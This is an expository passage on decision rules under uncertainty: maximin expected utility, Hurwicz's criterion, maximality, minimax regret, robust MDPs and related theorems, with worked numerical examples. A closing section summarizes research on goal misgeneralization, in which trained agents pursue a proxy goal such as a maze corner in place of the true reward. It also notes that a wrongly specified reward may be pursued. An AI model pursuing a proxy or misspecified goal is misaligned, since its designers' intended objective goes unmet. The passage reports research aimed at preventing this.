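An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions, for some utility function. Its preferences determine the set uniquely and the utility function up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

The fourth axiom, certainty independence, replaces the independence axiom of standard theory, which requires that a preference between two acts stay the same when both are mixed with any third act. Gilboa and colleagues explain the change with two acts and two states. One act pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other pays 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing about the states may be indifferent between them. If each act is mixed evenly with the first one, the first act is unchanged, but the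 second now pays 1/2 in both states. Independence requires the agent to remain indifferent, although it has a good reason to prefer the sure 1/2. Certainty independence allows this preference because it covers only mixtures with constant acts, which cannot hedge one act more than another. With full independence, the agent's set of distributions contains only one, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

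The fifth axiom, uncertainty aversion, makes the agent judge an act by its lowest expected utility instead of, say, its highest. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, interpret it as a taste for evening out utility across states, which leaves the agent less exposed if it has the probabilities wrong. They also remove the need for lotteries, which assume known probabilities from the start. Their acts give an ordinary prize in each state, and they measure utility with a sequence of prizes. Moving up one step in the sequence if some event does not happen exactly makes up for a fixed worsening of the prize if it does. The steps are therefore equal in utility, and the maximin rule follows without any probabilities among the assumptions.

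The axioms show that the rule is coherent, but not that anyone must adopt it. Gilboa and colleagues present their list as a suggestion, because the violations that would embarrass a person may depend on culture or personality.

### Harsanyi's traveller

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) criticizes the philosopher John Rawls for using maximin to derive principles of justice. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job close to home and an excellent job in Chicago, which she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of the first choice is a poor job and the worst outcome of the second is death in a plane crash, so a maximin agent must stay in New York, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that such an agent could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He attributes the problem to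 maximin violating continuity, because a possible disaster determines the choice no matter how small its probability.

This is an objection to comparing worst outcomes. Suppose the New York job has a utility of 0, the Chicago job 10 and death −100,000, and the evidence puts the chance of a crash between 1 in 20 million and 1 in a million. Even at the higher probability, the expected utility of flying is about 9.9, so maximin expected utility recommends the Chicago job. The traveller would take the New York job only if she could not rule out a crash probability of about 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a crash affects the choice less and less as its highest plausible probability approaches zero.

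Harsanyi also has to assume that the traveller runs no risk of dying in New York. Otherwise, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and a rule that compares worst outcomes no longer favours either.

Harsanyi's other argument does apply to maximin expected utility. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when it does about as well as maximizing expected utility. When the two recommend very different policies, he finds expected utility right every time. But his everyday examples involve risks with long records, for which Γ would be narrow and the two rules would usually agree. When there is no record, an act's expected utility depends on which distribution the agent uses, so Harsanyi's comparison can't be made until the agent has chosen one.

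Other economists objected to Rawls that only people with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Sunstein accepts a version of the objection when the probability has known bounds. If a catastrophe has a chance of between 0.02% and 0.05%, someone who always removes the worst outcome would pay almost any price to prevent it. Someone who follows maximin expected utility would use the 0.05% figure and pay at most one two-thousandth of the harm.

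Rawls limited the rule to cases when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the rule guarantees, and would find the bad outcomes of the alternatives hard to accept. Sunstein considers the objection that these limits make the rule trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unquantifiable risk of disaster. But real precautions are expensive, and he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is and what the agent gives up by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin over outcomes selects the first option, although this may give up 5 to save 1. Minimax regret includes this comparison in the rule.

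### Hostile Nature and unlucky worlds

Another objection is that the rule makes sense only for an agent with strange beliefs. Among unrandomized acts, the maximin agent chooses just as a Bayesian would if it were certain that Nature picks the worst member of Γ for it after seeing its choice. Suppose that one of two tennis players beats the other 99% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which player is better. A bookmaker offers 2-to-1 odds on either player. For either bet, the lowest expected gain per unit staked is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97, so the maximin agent refuses both, as if betting on a player made that player the weaker one.

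But the two agents behave differently once they can randomize. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which player to back, and then sticks to the bet, its expected gain is (1.97 − 0.97)/2 = 0.5 whichever player is better. The maximin agent therefore accepts the bet. The agent that believes in a hostile Nature still refuses, because it expects Nature to see how the coin lands before choosing which player is better.

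The axioms also contain nothing about Nature's intentions. The maximin agent evaluates a bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" as if it held 60 black balls. Each evaluation gives a guaranteed minimum, and the agent does not have to believe either description of the urn. Within a single decision, though, it can act like an agent with a pessimistic belief. With p between 0.05 and 0.4 in the three-plan example, it takes the middle plan, as would an agent convinced that p is 0.4. The two agents differ on a separate bet that pays 1 if the model is wrong. The agent that believes p is 0.4 would pay up to 0.4 for it, but the maximin agent would pay no more than 0.05, because the worst case for this bet is that the model is usually right.

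Ordinary suspicion explains some of the human reluctance to take such bets, since people who offer bets often know more than those who accept them. A Bayesian can be suspicious too, and suspicion sometimes conflicts with maximin. Suppose you will draw a ball from Ellsberg's urn after a fair coin is tossed, and you win on black if the coin lands heads or on yellow if it lands tails. The coin lands tails, and a casino employee who has seen it offers to let you win on red instead. A maximin agent accepts, because the chance of drawing red is known to be 1/3 and the chance of drawing yellow may be zero. A suspicious agent refuses, because the employee may know that most of the balls are yellow.

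An agent could also make maximin choices because of what it cares about. It might believe that every distribution in Γ describes a real world containing a copy of itself, and care only about the copy that faces the worst odds. Critics reply that maximin counts misfortune twice, because utilities already include how much the agent minds a bad result. For example, programmers may prefer a program that always responds within 200 milliseconds, and takes 150 on average, to one that averages 125 but occasionally takes 20 seconds. If a long delay breaks other software, it does far more harm than the lost time. Once the losses include that harm, ordinary expected utility recommends the program that is slower on average.

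Including caution in the utilities works for known risks, but it cannot account for Ellsberg's urn. Each bet there has the same two prizes, so changing their utilities cannot make a Bayesian prefer both red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". A critic can still call that pair of preferences a mistake, but cannot explain it as caution missing from the utilities.

The rule also doesn't protect the agent from bad luck. In another example, an agent faces one of two boxes, each with two drawers, and doesn't know which box it is. Drawer B holds a sure gain of 2 in the first box and 10 in the second. Drawer A holds a gamble that loses 1,000 with a probability of 99%, and otherwise wins 99,300 in the first box and 99,400 in the second. The gamble's expected value is 3 in the first box and 4 in the second. Under maximin, the agent opens drawer A because its lowest expected value is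 3, while drawer B's is 2, and so it loses 1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. An agent that thinks the boxes equally likely would open drawer B, which has an expected value of 6 compared with 3.5 for drawer A.

If these figures are utilities, a Bayesian that knew it was facing the first box would also open drawer A. The example shows that maximin expected utility guards against wrong probabilities but otherwise leads to the same gambles as Bayesian expected utility. Under either rule, an agent that wants to avoid ruin has to reflect that in its utilities.

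Critics also point out that nobody can optimize the true worst case in a complex world. Even a coin bet has a worst case far worse than losing the stake, such as the laws of physics changing so that everyone suffers forever, and no available act rules this out. Worst-case design does work for small systems such as train controls, but a crash is so bad that maximizing expected utility leads to the same precautions. The maximin agent avoids the problem by taking the worst case only over Γ, but it must then justify which uncertainties go into Γ and which get ordinary probabilities.

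### Bets that are good only together

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on tails. The lowest expected gain of either bet is 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −$0.06, so a maximin agent rejects each bet on its own. Together they cost $1 and always pay $1.10. A Bayesian would accept at least one of the bets whatever probability they assigned to heads, and at 0.5 each bet has an expected gain of 5 cents.

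A maximin agent that considers each bet in isolation therefore misses a certain gain of 10 cents. If it considers them together, it takes both. The value of a pair need not be the sum of the values of its parts. For example, two medicines that are harmful separately may cure a disease in combination. Even when the agent rejects both bets, it only misses a profit, whereas the victim of a Dutch book accepts a set of bets that add up to a certain loss.

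The case is harder when a fair coin decides which one of the two bets the agent will get. The agent accepts if it must commit before the fair coin is tossed, because its expected gain is 5 cents whatever the bias of the betting coin, but it refuses either bet if it sees the result of the toss first. It would therefore prefer not to look, and this aversion to free information is a problem for any account of how such agents learn.

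### How wide the set should be

If the choice of Γ is arbitrary, so is the degree of caution. We can test this in the three-plan example by widening Γ around the best guess of 0.1. The table gives each plan's worst expected loss, and the last column shows how much worse the chosen plan does than the bold plan if the best guess is right.

| Range of p | Cautious | Middle | Bold | Choice | Extra loss at p = 0.1 |
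|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 to 0.11 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.2 | Bold | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 4 | 2.45 | 3.0 | Middle | 0.3 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 4 | 2.9 | 6.0 | Middle | 0.3 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 4 | 3.8 | 12.0 | Middle | 0.3 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 4 | 4.1 | 14.0 | Cautious | 2.0 |
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 20.0 | Cautious | 2.0 |

The choice changes only when the upper end of the range passes 0.118 or 2/3. The charge of pessimism is therefore weak here, mainly because the middle plan is a good compromise. Without it, the agent would switch directly from the bold plan to the cautious one at p = 0.2, and with a range of 0 to 0.3 it would lose 2.0 units of utility whenever the best guess was right.

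Evidence can also set the width. Given the record of two failures in 20 cases, the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.19 at the 50% confidence level, 0.32 at 95% and 0.39 at 99%. The agent takes the middle plan at all three levels. It would take the cautious plan only at a confidence level above 99.9999%. Gilboa and colleagues compare choosing the set to choosing a significance level in statistics, and call what counts as hard evidence "ultimately a subjective matter". The choice of confidence level is subjective here too, but it barely affects which plan the agent takes.

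A Bayesian can respond to scarce data without a new rule. If it starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, then after two failures in 20 cases it gives the model a 3/22 (0.136) probability of being wrong this time, and it takes the middle plan too. But a Bayesian that starts with more confidence in the model may arrive at 0.1 and take the bold plan. If the agent chooses between the plans only once, being unsure about p doesn't affect its choice, because each plan's expected loss depends only on the average value of p. The Bayesian's caution depends on its prior, much as the maximin agent's depends on Γ. Sunstein notes that many economists, including Milton Friedman, reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty because people's choices reveal probabilities. He answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't mean that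 the dogs never face real uncertainty.

Confidence intervals don't help when the agent has no comparable cases. Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to apply the maximin rule only to credible threats, and observes that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves some judgement of its probability. Such judgements can also become outdated quickly. Earlier defenders of the rule applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

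Critics also ask why an agent that assumes the worst about a coin's bias doesn't assume the worst about which side will land up. If it did, it would be following the rule that Harsanyi ridiculed. One answer is that the agent knows how often a coin with a given bias lands heads, but has no comparable basis for giving probabilities to the possible biases. An agent can misapply this distinction, however. Suppose the tennis match is already over and the agent hasn't heard the result. If it reasons that the probability of either player having won must now be 0 or 1, and puts both values in Γ, it will refuse to back either player even at odds of a billion to one. It should not have enlarged Γ, because its evidence is the same as it was before the match.

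Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities from the agent's preferences, so the question of how wide to make the set doesn't arise. In their 2010 paper, Gilboa and colleagues stress that this set need not match any set of probabilities given to the agent from outside. An economist can use the theorem to describe someone who already has preferences, but an agent that is still deciding how cautious to be can't use it to choose a set.

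### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less one-sided rule in 1951. An agent chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each act by

α × its best utility + (1 − α) × its worst utility.

With α = 0, this rule is maximin over outcomes. Hurwicz also described a version for an agent with a set Γ, which uses the highest and lowest expected utilities instead. In the three-plan example, this version gives the same choice as a Bayesian calculation with some p in the range, because no plan gets better as p rises. With α = 1/2 and the range 0.01 to 0.32, that p is the midpoint, 0.165, and the agent takes the middle plan. It switches to the bold plan if α is above about 0.65.

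The rule is not always equivalent to using a single probability distribution, because different acts can have their worst cases under different distributions. It can also conflict with uncertainty aversion. For example, an agent that knows nothing about two states might compare two acts, each of which pays 1 in a different state and 0 in the other. Each act scores α, while their even mixture pays 1/2 in both states, so it scores 1/2. If α is above 1/2, the agent prefers the uncertain acts to the sure payoff. Some of Ellsberg's subjects preferred the bets with unknown chances, and he considered them no less reasonable than the majority.

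*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains why Hurwicz looked only at the extremes. He wanted to know which rules are possible for an agent with no probabilities at all, and he assumed four things:

- Preferences are transitive, and the agent is indifferent between identical acts.
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
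- It does not matter which state receives which utility.
- Merging two states does not change the ranking of two acts if neither act distinguishes between those states.

These seemingly harmless assumptions imply that an agent cares only about an act's best and worst outcomes. Suppose one act pays 0, 0 and 10 in three states and another pays 10, 10 and 0. Each act pays the same amount in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves 0 and 10 against 10 and 0. Only the order differs, so the agent must be indifferent between receiving 10 in one state out of three and receiving it in two. Reordering the second act gives 0, 10 and 10, so any act that pays 0, 10 and something in between must be equally good as well.

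Most people would also assume that one act is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and strictly better in at least one. Adding this assumption makes the set of assumptions contradictory. An agent that makes no assumptions about probabilities cannot weigh the intermediate outcomes. A set Γ of limited width avoids this result because it lets the agent treat states differently according to the evidence about them.

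### Maximality and imprecise beliefs

The maximality rule forbids an act if some other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in Γ, and permits the rest. The table compares it with the other two rules in the three-plan example.

| Range of p | Maximin expected utility | Hurwicz, α = 1/2 | Permitted by maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 to 0.11 | Bold | Bold | Bold |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Middle | Bold | Bold, middle |
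| 0 to 0.3 | Middle | Middle | Bold, middle |
| 0 to 0.7 | Cautious | Middle | All three |

As Γ widens, maximality permits more acts rather than becoming more cautious, so it avoids the charge of pessimism but gives less guidance. It still settles easy cases, such as Sunstein's example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Experts cannot assign probabilities within that range, but the regulation is worth having at every point in it.

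A recent debate about imprecise beliefs concerns harder cases. Suppose an agent puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction between 0.45 and 0.65. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, and opposing the pause has the opposite effects. Supporting the pause then has an expected utility between −0.1 and 0.3, opposing it has an expected utility between −0.3 and 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Maximality permits all three. Maximin expected utility recommends either doing nothing or tossing a coin to choose between support and opposition, and Hurwicz's rule with α = 1/2 recommends support.

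Opponents of maximality object that it discards information. The range leans towards success, yet the verdict would be the same for a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Maximality permits an act if there is one distribution under which the act does better than each alternative, however implausible that distribution is. Defenders can answer that the agent has no weights to put on the values inside the range. If it had them, it could average the values into one probability and would not need a set. This answer is convincing only if the agent cannot judge 0.55 to be more plausible than 0.45.

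Gilboa and colleagues connect maximality with maximin by distinguishing two kinds of rational preference. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. In their model, an objectively rational preference for one act over another requires the first to be at least as good as the second under every distribution in the set. This unanimity rule, which Truman Bewley introduced, leaves many pairs of acts unranked. The agent still has to choose, so it needs a second, complete ranking.

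Two conditions link the rankings. Consistency requires the complete ranking to respect every objectively rational preference. Caution requires the agent to rank a constant act at least as high as an uncertain one unless it can show that the uncertain act is at least as good. Together with the more basic axioms, these conditions imply that the complete ranking follows maximin expected utility over the same set.

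The cautious plan is a constant act, so Caution applies to it. If p may be as high as 0.3, the agent cannot show that the bold plan is at least as good as the cautious one, because the bold plan's expected loss at 0.3 is 6. Caution therefore requires the agent to rank the cautious plan at least as high as the bold one. The middle plan's expected loss never exceeds 2.9, so the agent can defend choosing it over the cautious plan. Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is much more demanding than Consistency and is the reason the maximin rule is so extreme. An agent that drops Caution can apply maximin to a smaller set inside Γ, such as p between 0.05 and 0.15, or even to a single distribution.

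## Minimax regret as a less pessimistic rule

Under a minimax rule, a single state can determine the choice even if every act does about equally badly there. Suppose the three-plan example has a third state, a general strike, in which the cautious plan loses 30, the middle plan 31 and the bold plan 29.9. Wald's rule now selects the bold plan, because its worst loss is the smallest. Compared with the cautious plan, the agent loses 0.1 less in a strike, but it loses 20 instead of 4 if its model is wrong.

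Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, proposed a version of the rule that avoids this. The regret of an act in a given state is its loss minus the loss of the best act in that state. Minimax regret selects the act with the smallest maximum regret. In a strike, the three plans have regrets of 0.1, 1.1 and 0, so the strike no longer affects the choice.

Savage is more famous for the Bayesian theory in his 1954 book. In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli (2011) argues that this theory was the by-product of Savage's attempt to rebuild traditional statistics along Wald's lines, an attempt that Savage himself said had failed.

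### The three plans compared by regret

Without the strike, the bold plan is best if the model is right, with a loss of 0, and the cautious plan is best if the model is wrong, with a loss of 4.

| Plan | Regret if the model is right | Regret if the model is wrong | Largest regret | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bold | 0 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

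If p can be anything from 0 to 1, minimax loss selects the cautious plan and minimax regret selects the middle one. An agent that can randomize can slightly lower its maximum expected regret by taking the middle plan with probability 16/17 and the bold plan with probability 1/17. Its expected regret is 32/17, or about 1.88, whether the model is right or wrong.

Minimizing regret also helps with the pair of 50-cent coin bets that a maximin agent refused. For either bet, accepting can turn out up to 6 cents worse on average than declining, while declining can turn out up to 16 cents worse than accepting. An agent that minimizes maximum regret without randomizing therefore accepts both bets, even if it considers them separately, and makes a certain profit of 10 cents.

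Minimax regret can still be pessimistic. Harsanyi's traveller has a regret of 10 if she stays in New York and the flight would have been safe, and a regret of 100,000 if she flies and the plane crashes. If she puts no limit on the probability of a crash and does not randomize, she stays in New York, as she would under Wald's rule. If she knows that the probability is at most 1 in a million, her expected regret from flying is at most 0.1, and she flies. Minimax regret gives less weight to states in which every act does badly, but only evidence about probabilities can reduce the weight of an unlikely disaster that one act would have avoided.

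### The derived game

At a given p, the expected regrets of the cautious, middle and bold plans are 4(1 − p), 2 − p and 16p. The smallest of the three regrets is highest at p = 2/17, where it equals 32/17. This is also the worst-case regret of the best randomized act, so minimax regret is another maximum-entropy problem, with regret as the loss. The least favourable p is now about 0.118, close to the agent's best guess of 0.1, whereas under the original losses every p from 2/3 to 1 was least favourable.

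Grünwald and Dawid treat this as a special case of what they call the derived game. Nature now picks a distribution P from a set Ω, and the agent's loss is the amount by which its act falls short of the Bayes act against P:

D(P, a) = L(P, a) − H(P).

If Nature randomizes, it draws P from a prior Π over the members of Ω. The entropy of this prior in the derived game is

H(P_Π) − the average of H(P) under Π,

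where P_Π is the mixture of the distributions in Ω, weighted by Π. This entropy is the expected value of learning which P is the true one. At p = 0.1, for example, learning whether the model is right was worth 1.6. The least favourable p is the one at which this information would be worth most.

This regret is the same as Savage's if Ω contains only certainties, which here are p = 0 and p = 1. If the agent instead takes Ω to be the range from 0.01 to 0.32, it compares each plan with the best plan for an agent that knows p but not the state. The largest regrets are then 3.80 for the cautious plan, 1.83 for the middle plan and 3.44 for the bold plan. The best mixture takes the middle plan about 65% of the time and the bold plan otherwise, and its largest regret is 1.19. This mixture is bolder than the earlier one because an agent that knows only p is a less demanding standard of comparison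 than one that knows the state.

Grünwald and Dawid prove that the derived game has a minimax act and a definite value under much the same conditions as for the original game. The two added conditions are that H has a lower bound over Ω and that Ω is "tight", which roughly means that its members do not spread their probability out without limit.

Under logarithmic loss, D(P, Q) is the KL divergence of P from the forecast Q. The entropy of a prior is the mutual information between P and the outcome, which measures how much the outcome reveals about P on average. The minimax theorem then becomes a result already known in information theory, the redundancy-capacity theorem, which equates the smallest worst-case redundancy with the capacity. Redundancy is the extra message length a code needs because its designer did not know the source. Capacity is the most information a channel can carry when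 the signal is the choice of source and the receiver sees the outcome.

We can check this with the forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is either 0.2 or 0.9. Under logarithmic loss, the robust Bayes forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.693 nats in both cases. Its regret is 0.193 nats if the true chance is 0.2 and 0.368 nats if it is 0.9. The regret is larger in the second case because a forecaster who knew the true chance would have a lower expected loss there. The minimax-regret forecast is 0.562, with a regret of 0.276 nats in both cases. The least favourable prior gives the two cases probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52, and the mutual information under this prior is also 0.276 nats, or about 0.4 bits per day.

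### A plan that nobody would choose

Suppose the agent can also choose a fourth plan, which loses 100 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A Bayesian would take it only if p were at least 0.96. But adding this plan lowers the smallest possible loss under a wrong model from 4 to 0, so every plan's regret now equals its loss. The largest regrets are 4 for the cautious plan, 5 for the middle plan, 20 for the bold plan and 100 for the new one. The agent therefore switches from the middle plan to the cautious plan, and randomizing no longer helps it.

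Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing an option not change the ranking of the others. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimizes regret is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Maximin expected utility avoids this problem because an act's lowest expected utility does not depend on which other acts are available.

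Other baselines also depend on which options are available. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) considers replacing the smallest loss with the mean or median loss of those options. With the mean, adding the fourth plan still moves the agent from the middle plan to the cautious one. With the median, adding one such plan doesn't change the choice, but adding two moves the agent to the cautious plan. The paper reports one advantage of minimax regret over minimax cost, a lower average cost in simulations with two scenarios.

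One reply is that the fourth plan is relevant because it shows that the agent could have avoided the loss of 4 under a wrong model. This is persuasive if someone will judge the agent in hindsight by what it could have achieved. But the losses were supposed to include every consequence the agent cares about, including any such judgement.

A more limited defence of minimax regret is that it satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state cannot change the choice among the others. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, include this among the axioms they adopt from the economist Jörg Stoye. For example, adding a fourth plan with losses of 100 and 4 would have no effect, because the cautious plan already limits the loss to 4 if the model is wrong. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, the axiom rules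 out the decoy effect, in which a shopper's choice between two products changes when the shop adds a third that is plainly worse than one of them. But the plan with losses of 100 and 0 is strictly the best if the model is wrong, so the axiom does not prevent it from changing the choice.

The agent can also fix the baseline in advance. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the menu that defines regret to differ from the menu of acts the agent chooses from. If the agent always measures regret against the original three plans, adding the fourth doesn't change how it ranks them. But the agent has to justify its reference menu, and a different menu can make it more or less cautious.

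Maximin violates a different axiom, full independence. A maximin agent is indifferent between the two acts that each pay 1 in a different state, but not after each is mixed evenly with the first. A minimax regret agent remains indifferent, because both resulting acts have a largest regret of 1/2. Minimax regret satisfies full independence for mixtures, provided that we mix every option on the menu in the same way. Neither rule satisfies both kinds of independence, and an agent that satisfies both, along with the other standard axioms, must be a Bayesian.

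### Regret and evidence

Savage's rule treats every p alike, however poorly it fits the record. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by a weight. In the three-plan example, we can set the weight of each p to the probability it gives to the agent's record, divided by the highest probability that any p gives to that record. With two failures in 20 cases, the largest weighted regret is 3.61 for the cautious plan, 1.90 for the middle plan and 1.94 for the bold plan, so the agent narrowly prefers the middle plan. With 20 failures in 200 cases, the bold plan's largest weighted regret falls to 1.64 and the middle plan's stays at 1.90, so the agent chooses the bold plan. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, without ever having to choose a cut-off for p.

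Before seeing any data, an agent can also choose a rule for how to respond to it. Lim and Park show that a rule with the smallest worst-case regret at this stage can look unreasonable once the data are in. They apply such a rule to an experiment with 500 Saudi men, half of whom learned how many other men support women working outside the home. The outcome was whether a man signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men did so, compared with 1 of the 16 uninformed men. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.041 in favour of informing people, but an agent following the minimax-regret rule would not inform them.

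The rule scores each group by its sign-ups minus its refusals, which gives −16 for the informed men and −14 for the others. The informed group scores lower only because it is larger. This scoring is a best response to a prior under which the two sign-up rates always sum to 1, so that a refusal in one group is as informative as a sign-up in the other. The observed rates of 23% and 6% make that prior implausible. Lim and Park find 18 subgroups, some overlapping, in which an agent following the rule withholds the information although a test at the 10% level supports giving it. If the agent instead minimizes its largest regret over a confidence interval calculated after the experiment, it gives the information in all 18.

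### Maximum entropy and minimax regret on the same data

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Partially Identified Problems* (Golan and Perloff, 2025) compares minimax regret with maximizing Shannon entropy when some outcomes are missing. One of its examples, taken from the economist Charles Manski, concerns young offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of those confined committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89% who were not confined, 41% committed no new offence in that time. The problem is to decide whether the state should confine all such offenders or none.

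The data do not show what would have happened to each offender under the other sentence. If the state confined everyone, the share who did not reoffend could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.915. If it confined no one, the share would be between 0.365 and 0.475. We can apply all three rules to these ranges.

| Rule | Confine all | Confine none | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: lowest share without a new offence | 0.025 | 0.365 | None |
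| Minimax regret: largest shortfall | 0.450 | 0.550 | All |
| Maximum entropy: estimated share | 0.470 | 0.420 | All |

Maximum entropy splits the missing outcomes evenly, so its estimate is the midpoint of each range. With two options whose ranges are independent, minimax regret also favours the option with the higher midpoint, as long as the agent cannot randomize. The two rules therefore had to agree here, and they favour confinement largely because judges seldom used it. Both treat the 89% whose outcomes under confinement are unknown as if half would stay out of trouble, which is far better than the 23% observed among those who were confined.

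In simulations of this kind of choice, Golan and Perloff report a lower maximum regret for maximum entropy than for Manski's rule in 38 of 40 settings. With samples of 100 and 90% of people receiving the same treatment, maximum regret is 0.277 for maximum entropy and 0.402 for Manski's rule. Manski's rule approximates minimax regret by treating the sample as if it were the whole population. The comparison shows a weakness of this approximation, since by definition no rule can have a lower maximum regret than true minimax regret.

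Golan and Perloff also compare Shannon entropy with three other criteria for inferring the probabilities of a six-sided die. Shannon entropy has the lowest maximum regret in six of seven experiments. However, they calculate regret by treating each of the other criteria in turn as correct. The four criteria belong to one family, with orders 0, 1, 2 and 3, and Shannon entropy has order 1, so it may do well only because its answers lie between those of the others. Golan and Perloff do not claim that their results hold more generally.

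### Worst-case priors over environments

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) applies Grünwald and Dawid's theory to an agent that acts repeatedly. A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies how the agent's actions change the state of its environment and what reward follows. The agent does not know which MDP it faces, so it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well under the worst prior over MDPs.

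They define regret in two ways, comparing the agent's policy either with the best policy for the prior or with a policy that knows the true MDP. Under the first definition, the entropy, which is the smallest achievable regret, is zero for every prior, so maximizing it cannot identify a worst prior. Under the second, the entropy is the value of learning which MDP is the true one, as in the derived game.

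The suggested algorithm for finding a robust policy keeps a weight for each of N policies. In each round, the agent draws a policy in proportion to the weights, Nature picks the prior that is worst for the current weights, and each policy's weight then grows according to its expected reward under that prior. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent's average reward over K rounds is at most 2√(ln N / K) below that of the best fixed policy. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.05. This version maximizes worst-case reward, but the same steps work with regrets.

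The difficulty is the number of policies. An environment with only 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Sampling reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy, but Androulakis and Dimitrakakis know of no useful procedure for large problems, and they report no experiments.

### Training against goal misgeneralization

A later line of work trains a neural network against an adversary that searches for environments with high regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses this method to address goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always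 goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so ordinary training may never correct it. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the mouse will usually fail.

But its regret in the other 1% of mazes is high, so a regret-maximizing adversary would select those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its expected reward is within ε of the optimum on any mix of mazes. The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole maze, which allows one policy to be optimal in every maze and makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. In the three-plan example, the agent cannot see whether its model is wrong, so it cannot reduce its worst-case regret below 1.88. The guarantee weakens by a similar amount when the agent cannot fully observe its environment.

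The experiments use three kinds of maze, each with a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. The baseline is domain randomization, which draws training mazes from a fixed distribution. The last column gives the share of training mazes in which the two goals must lead to different behaviour before the baseline learns the true one.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share the baseline needs |
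|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

The regret-based methods keep a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. PLR, the simpler method, only reuses mazes it has already drawn, while ACCEL also makes small edits to them. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based variant learned the true goal when 1% of the mazes distinguished between the goals. When ACCEL was given the exact best reward for each maze, it succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of such mazes tested, down to 0.001%.

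Without this access, the methods must estimate regret from the best reward the agent has achieved so far. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than the baseline. The agent rarely achieved a high reward by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates understated its regret there. If no training maze distinguished between the goals, the methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could create such a maze. Some policies that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

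Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimizes the agent's reward, as maximin would require. It quickly filled its collection with mazes in which the agent earned nothing. The generators place walls at random, so some mazes have no route to the cheese. Every policy earns zero in these mazes, so all policies are equally good under maximin and the agent has nothing to learn from. The resulting agents performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. The regret-based methods soon discarded unsolvable mazes because the regret in them is zero.

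All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes that separate the goals. The method protects against an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not against the designer specifying the wrong reward. If the reward is wrong in unusual situations, the adversary may select those situations and train the agent to pursue what the reward mistakenly favors.

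## Distributionally robust optimization and robust control

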